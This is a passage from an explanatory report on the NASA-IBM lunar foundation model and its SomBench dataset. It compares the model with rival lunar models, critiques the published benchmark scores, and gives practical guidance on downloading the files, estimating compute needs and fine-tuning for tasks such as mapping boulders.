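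The claims about SomBench are harder to defend. IBM announced that no unified public dataset had existed before, and TechRadar's *IBM is launching a new open source AI model* repeated the claim. Patil and colleagues write that "no unified, co-registered dataset exists" for modern machine learning, yet they cite Moonstone shortly afterwards. Moonstone's aligned maps were already on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, with a fixed split for testing. The LunarFM team had also released an aligned dataset. Prasad and Mazumder's claim to the first multimodal benchmark for lunar foundation models looks sound, because SomBench came two months later and the LunarFM team calls its own tests illustrative.

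IBM Research describes the NASA-IBM LFM as the first AI model to integrate different modalities, viewing angles and spatial scales, which is true if it means all three together. Among these models, only the NASA-IBM LFM was trained on both metre-scale and regional images, and it also takes the lighting and viewing angles of each photograph as input. Fraccaro and colleagues also claim that SomBench is the largest aligned collection of several kinds of lunar data, which appears to be correct, but neither claim shows that the model works better than the others.

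More models are likely to complicate such claims. *SelenoVLM*, for example, connects a masked autoencoder for lunar maps to a language model that describes the geology in text.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

Each team compared its model against different baselines. Fraccaro and colleagues used ImageNet models and copies with random starting weights, and Prasad and Mazumder added Earth models. Girona-Mata and colleagues call Moonstone complementary to their work but do not test it.

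Moonstone's and LunarFM's geology scores are hard to compare, although both teams used the USGS map with 49 classes. Moonstone's frozen encoder scored 52.4%, and LunarFM's embeddings scored 33.6%. But a Moonstone patch covers as much ground as 16 LunarFM chips, and the most common unit in a large area may be easier or harder to identify than in a small one. Moonstone's patches were also split at random between training and test sets, so a test patch often has training patches right beside it. In LunarFM's own tests, changing only the split moved accuracy by 19 points, about the same as the gap between the two models.

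Crater scores are even less comparable. Moonstone's 0.768 measures how well it shades in craters more than 10 km wide, while the NASA-IBM LFM's score of about 0.25 measures how well it draws boxes around craters that are typically 1.7 km wide. The second task is much harder and is scored more strictly.

A fair comparison would give every model the same test areas, labels, scoring method, number of labelled examples and number of trials to find good training settings. It would also include several runs of each model with different seeds. To find the most useful released model, researchers should let each one use the input data it was built for, after removing any map that contains the answer. They would have to retrain all three on the same channels to find the best training method.

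Geology would be a practical place to start. Each of the 12,600 Moonstone patches between 70° south and 70° north contains exactly 16 LunarFM chips, so researchers could combine the chips' embeddings to describe the patch. They could cover the same area with several WAC images for the NASA-IBM LFM. The comparison should also include a random forest trained on simple averages of the original channels, to show whether any of the foundation models is worth the extra computation.

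The test areas should be places that none of the models trained on. The NASA-IBM team held out about 10% of its data for testing, and the LunarFM team about 23%. If the two splits are independent, the held-out areas should overlap on about 2% of the Moon, or roughly 800,000 square kilometres. Moonstone has trained on all of that area, but retraining it without the area would take only about 40 GPU-hours.

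## Obtaining, adapting and using the released files

Anyone can download the NASA-IBM LFM and SomBench for free. A researcher with one graphics processor and about a hundred labelled images could probably adapt the model to a new task, such as mapping boulders. Repeating the original training would take more work, because the team's list of released files does not include all the software.

### Where to find the files

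| Item | Location | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Amazon's open-data registry | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| Four test datasets | Hugging Face, SomBench collection | See the dataset pages |
| Trained model and pretraining settings | Hugging Face | See the model card |
| Fine-tuning code and settings | GitHub | See the code repository |
| TerraTorch toolkit | GitHub and Python's package installer | Apache 2.0 |

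Users can download the training data, which NASA lists as NASA Lunar FM Bench, without an Amazon account. The licence lets anyone copy, change or sell the data if they credit the source and say what they changed.

The terms for the model are less clear. The Next Web complained at the launch that IBM and NASA had not provided a licence or described the architecture. Fraccaro and colleagues describe the architecture in their paper but do not name a licence for the weights or the fine-tuning code. TerraTorch's licence allows commercial use but covers only the toolkit. Users should check the model card, the model's information page on Hugging Face, before they pass on the weights or build a product with them.

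Nvidia agreed in early September to buy Hugging Face, the model's main host, for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Any change of policy at Hugging Face would affect access to the training data less than access to the model, because Amazon also hosts the data.

A group trying to repeat the pretraining would have the data, a settings file for the main run, and the learning rates and batch sizes for the nine tokenizers. Fraccaro and colleagues do not list the pretraining program or the trained tokenizers among the released items. Without them, the group would have to write or adapt a training program and train its own tokenizers, whose codes would differ from the originals. It would also have to repackage the data, because the public version consists of about 43 million small files, which are slow to read one at a time. The paper is inconsistent about which of the averaged maps the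 team used, but the settings file may show this.

### Storage and computing

The full dataset takes up 42.48 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download would take

42.48 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 340,000 seconds

or about four days. At a tenth of that speed it would take more than five weeks. A group that needs all of it could instead rent computers in Amazon's Oregon region, where the files are.

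Most users need much less than the full dataset. Patil and colleagues provide two catalogues that list the location, lighting and missing data for each tile, so a user can choose suitable tiles before downloading only the layers the task needs. Based on the sizes that Fraccaro and colleagues report, a NAC tile with all its layers averages about 1.6 megabytes and a WAC tile about 53 megabytes.

Fraccaro and colleagues do not say what hardware they used for fine-tuning, but a rough estimate is possible. Full fine-tuning keeps four numbers in memory for each of the encoder's 85 million or so weights, which comes to about 1.4 gigabytes. Attention can take far more, because it compares every patch with every other patch. The encoder has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of comparisons, so at two bytes per comparison

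memory per image = 12 × 12 × (number of patches)² × 2 bytes

The table applies this formula to batches of four images, with patches 8 pixels wide.

| Input | Patches per image | Memory for attention |
|---|---:|---:|
| One NAC photograph, 256 pixels wide | 1,024 | 1.2 GB |
| One WAC photograph, 512 pixels wide | 4,096 | 19 GB |
| Eight polar maps, 256 pixels wide | 8,192 | 77 GB |

Newer software avoids storing all the comparisons at once, so actual memory use may be much lower, but the computation still rises steeply. A good consumer graphics card should be enough for metre-scale photographs. The other two tasks may need a data-centre processor, smaller batches or larger patches. LoRA saves little of this memory because training still has to send corrections back through every layer, a step that freezing the encoder avoids.

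### Adapting the model to map boulders

None of the four released tests covers boulders, although boulders are a hazard for landers. A boulder 5 m wide is far too small to see in a WAC image, so detecting one requires the NAC tiles, where it is still only 5 pixels wide and fills about 40% of an 8-pixel patch. Enlarging the photographs to twice their width would add no detail, but each patch would then cover 4 m of ground instead of 8 m. The model has not trained on enlarged images, so a user would need to test both versions to see which works better.

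The photograph should be the first input. The 3 m elevation map can hardly show a 5 m boulder, but slope might help because boulders often roll downhill and collect at the bottom. A separate run with slope added would test this. Diviner's much coarser rock map, where a tile includes it, is more useful for checking the results than as an input. Areas where the model finds many boulders should generally have high rock cover on that map.

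Next, annotators have to mark the boulders. The volcanic test had 100 training tiles, a reasonable number to start with. Annotators should include ground without boulders so the model has enough examples of what to ignore. They should also mark the rock without its shadow. When the Sun is 20° above the horizon, a boulder 2 m high casts a shadow about 5.5 m long, so a box that includes the shadow could be several times too large. Having two people mark some of the same tiles would show how much human labels disagree.

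The ten photometry sites can reduce this work, because one set of labels can be used for many of their aligned photographs. Twenty labelled areas with ten photographs each would give 200 training images, though from only 20 places. Users should check the alignment first, because a 2-pixel error matters for a boulder 5 pixels wide.

All the labelled tiles should come from SomBench's test group, which the team reserved for both fine-tuning and final tests. This group has about 92,000 NAC tiles, but they show far fewer places. If the team followed its 10% target, the group has about nine map zones outside the polar caps. The user might train on six, validate on one and keep two for the final test.

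If those zones contain too few boulders, the user could test on images from two more photometry sites. The camera team released these images while Patil and colleagues were writing their paper, too late to include them in SomBench. The user would have to cut them into tiles and check that the training data did not cover the same ground.

### Training and comparing the models

According to *TerraTorch*, users can install the toolkit with a single command and fine-tune a supported model without writing code. The lunar model also needs the team's code, which loads its encoder, resizes its patches and accepts new kinds of input.

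The settings for the metre-scale crater test are a good starting point, because that task also involves drawing boxes around small objects. The user would replace the images and labels, and might need to change three other settings:

- The detector starts from template boxes 4 to 96 pixels wide, which may be too large for the smallest boulders.
- It reports at most 600 objects per image, and a dense boulder field could contain more.
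- The learning rate rises gradually over the first 500 steps. With 100 tiles in batches of four, this would take 20 passes through the data. Training stops if the validation score has not improved for 15 passes, so it could end before the learning rate reaches its full value. A warm-up of about 50 steps would be safer.

Fraccaro and colleagues recommend LoRA by default and full fine-tuning when there are few labels. Their test scores clearly support full fine-tuning with few labels for ice prospectivity, but not for volcanic patches. A user with only 100 tiles should try all three methods and choose the one that performs best on the validation tiles.

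The comparison should include SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B, trained on the same labels with the same output layers. TerraTorch's search tool, Iterate, can run an equal number of trials for each model. The user would then train each model with five seeds and score it once on the test zones. Patil and colleagues refer to released weights for their SwinV2-B and ResNet-50 baselines. A user could use these to check that the software reproduces the published scores before trying anything new.

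### Mapping fault scarps

Lobate scarps are low steps in the ground, often tens of metres high, where the Moon's shrinking crust has broken and one side has slid over the other. They can run for several kilometres, so a NAC crop 256 m wide would show only a short piece of one. In a WAC tile, the whole scarp might be a line one or two pixels wide. One compromise is to reduce the resolution of NAC images to 5 m per pixel, as in part of the metre-scale crater test, so that a crop covers 1.28 km.

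Elevation and slope should help more with scarps than with boulders, because a scarp is a change in height. The volcanic test provides the better starting settings, since it trains the model to outline features. But its score, IoU, is a poor fit for thin lines. If a label is 3 pixels wide and an equally wide prediction is shifted sideways by one pixel, they overlap by 2 pixels and cover 4 in total, so the IoU is 0.5. It would be fairer to measure how much of the scarp's length has a prediction within a set distance.

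Finding aligned images may be the hardest part. Patil and colleagues selected about 4,000 NAC images of interesting features, including lobate scarps, but the aligned training tiles come from other image sets. Labels drawn on one scarp image may therefore not line up with another.

### Common mistakes

Missing pixels can stop training. The files mark each one as "not a number", and one such value can spread through the network's calculations until the loss is also "not a number". The catalogues flag tiles with gaps in the photographs or terrain layers, so a user can leave those tiles out or set the program to ignore the missing pixels.

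The team's fine-tuning code rotates and flips the training images, which can cause a less obvious error. This works for photographs, but the aspect map stores compass directions. If a program rotates a tile 90° clockwise and leaves the aspect values unchanged, a slope that now faces the right-hand side of the picture still has the value for north, so the aspect values no longer match the shading in the photograph. Fraccaro and colleagues do not say whether their code corrects for this, so anyone who combines aspect with photographs should check.

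A good average score can also hide failures. Besides scoring low-Sun and high-Sun images separately, the user should score boulders by size, since a map that misses most rocks under 3 m could give a lander's planners false confidence.

### Use since the release

By early December 2026, little had been published about how people were using the model. There were no known follow-up papers, download figures, workshops or NASA landing-site decisions based on it. Three months is a short time for outside researchers to label data, run experiments and publish a paper.

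TerraTorch already had many users. In May 2026, before the lunar release, the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 812 stars (users' bookmarks) and 155 copies of TerraTorch's code on GitHub. Those figures mostly reflect interest in models of the Earth.

The completed work with the LFM consists of the team's own tests and demonstrations. IBM's statement that crater mapping helps NASA choose safe landing sites is about crater maps in general. Live Science reported that researchers would refine the three initial uses over time. Fraccaro and colleagues plan to test the approach on other planetary bodies. Patil and colleagues say more advanced applications are under development but don't name them.

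Independent lunar scientists have published little or no assessment of the model. IBM Research interviewed two astronomers from the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, but its article reports their views on building telescopes on the Moon, not on the model.

The most specific outside opinion came from a journalist at The Next Web, who suggested that the dataset could matter more than the model because the lunar archive had been so hard to use. That is plausible, since researchers can use the data with any model, including one that outperforms the LFM.
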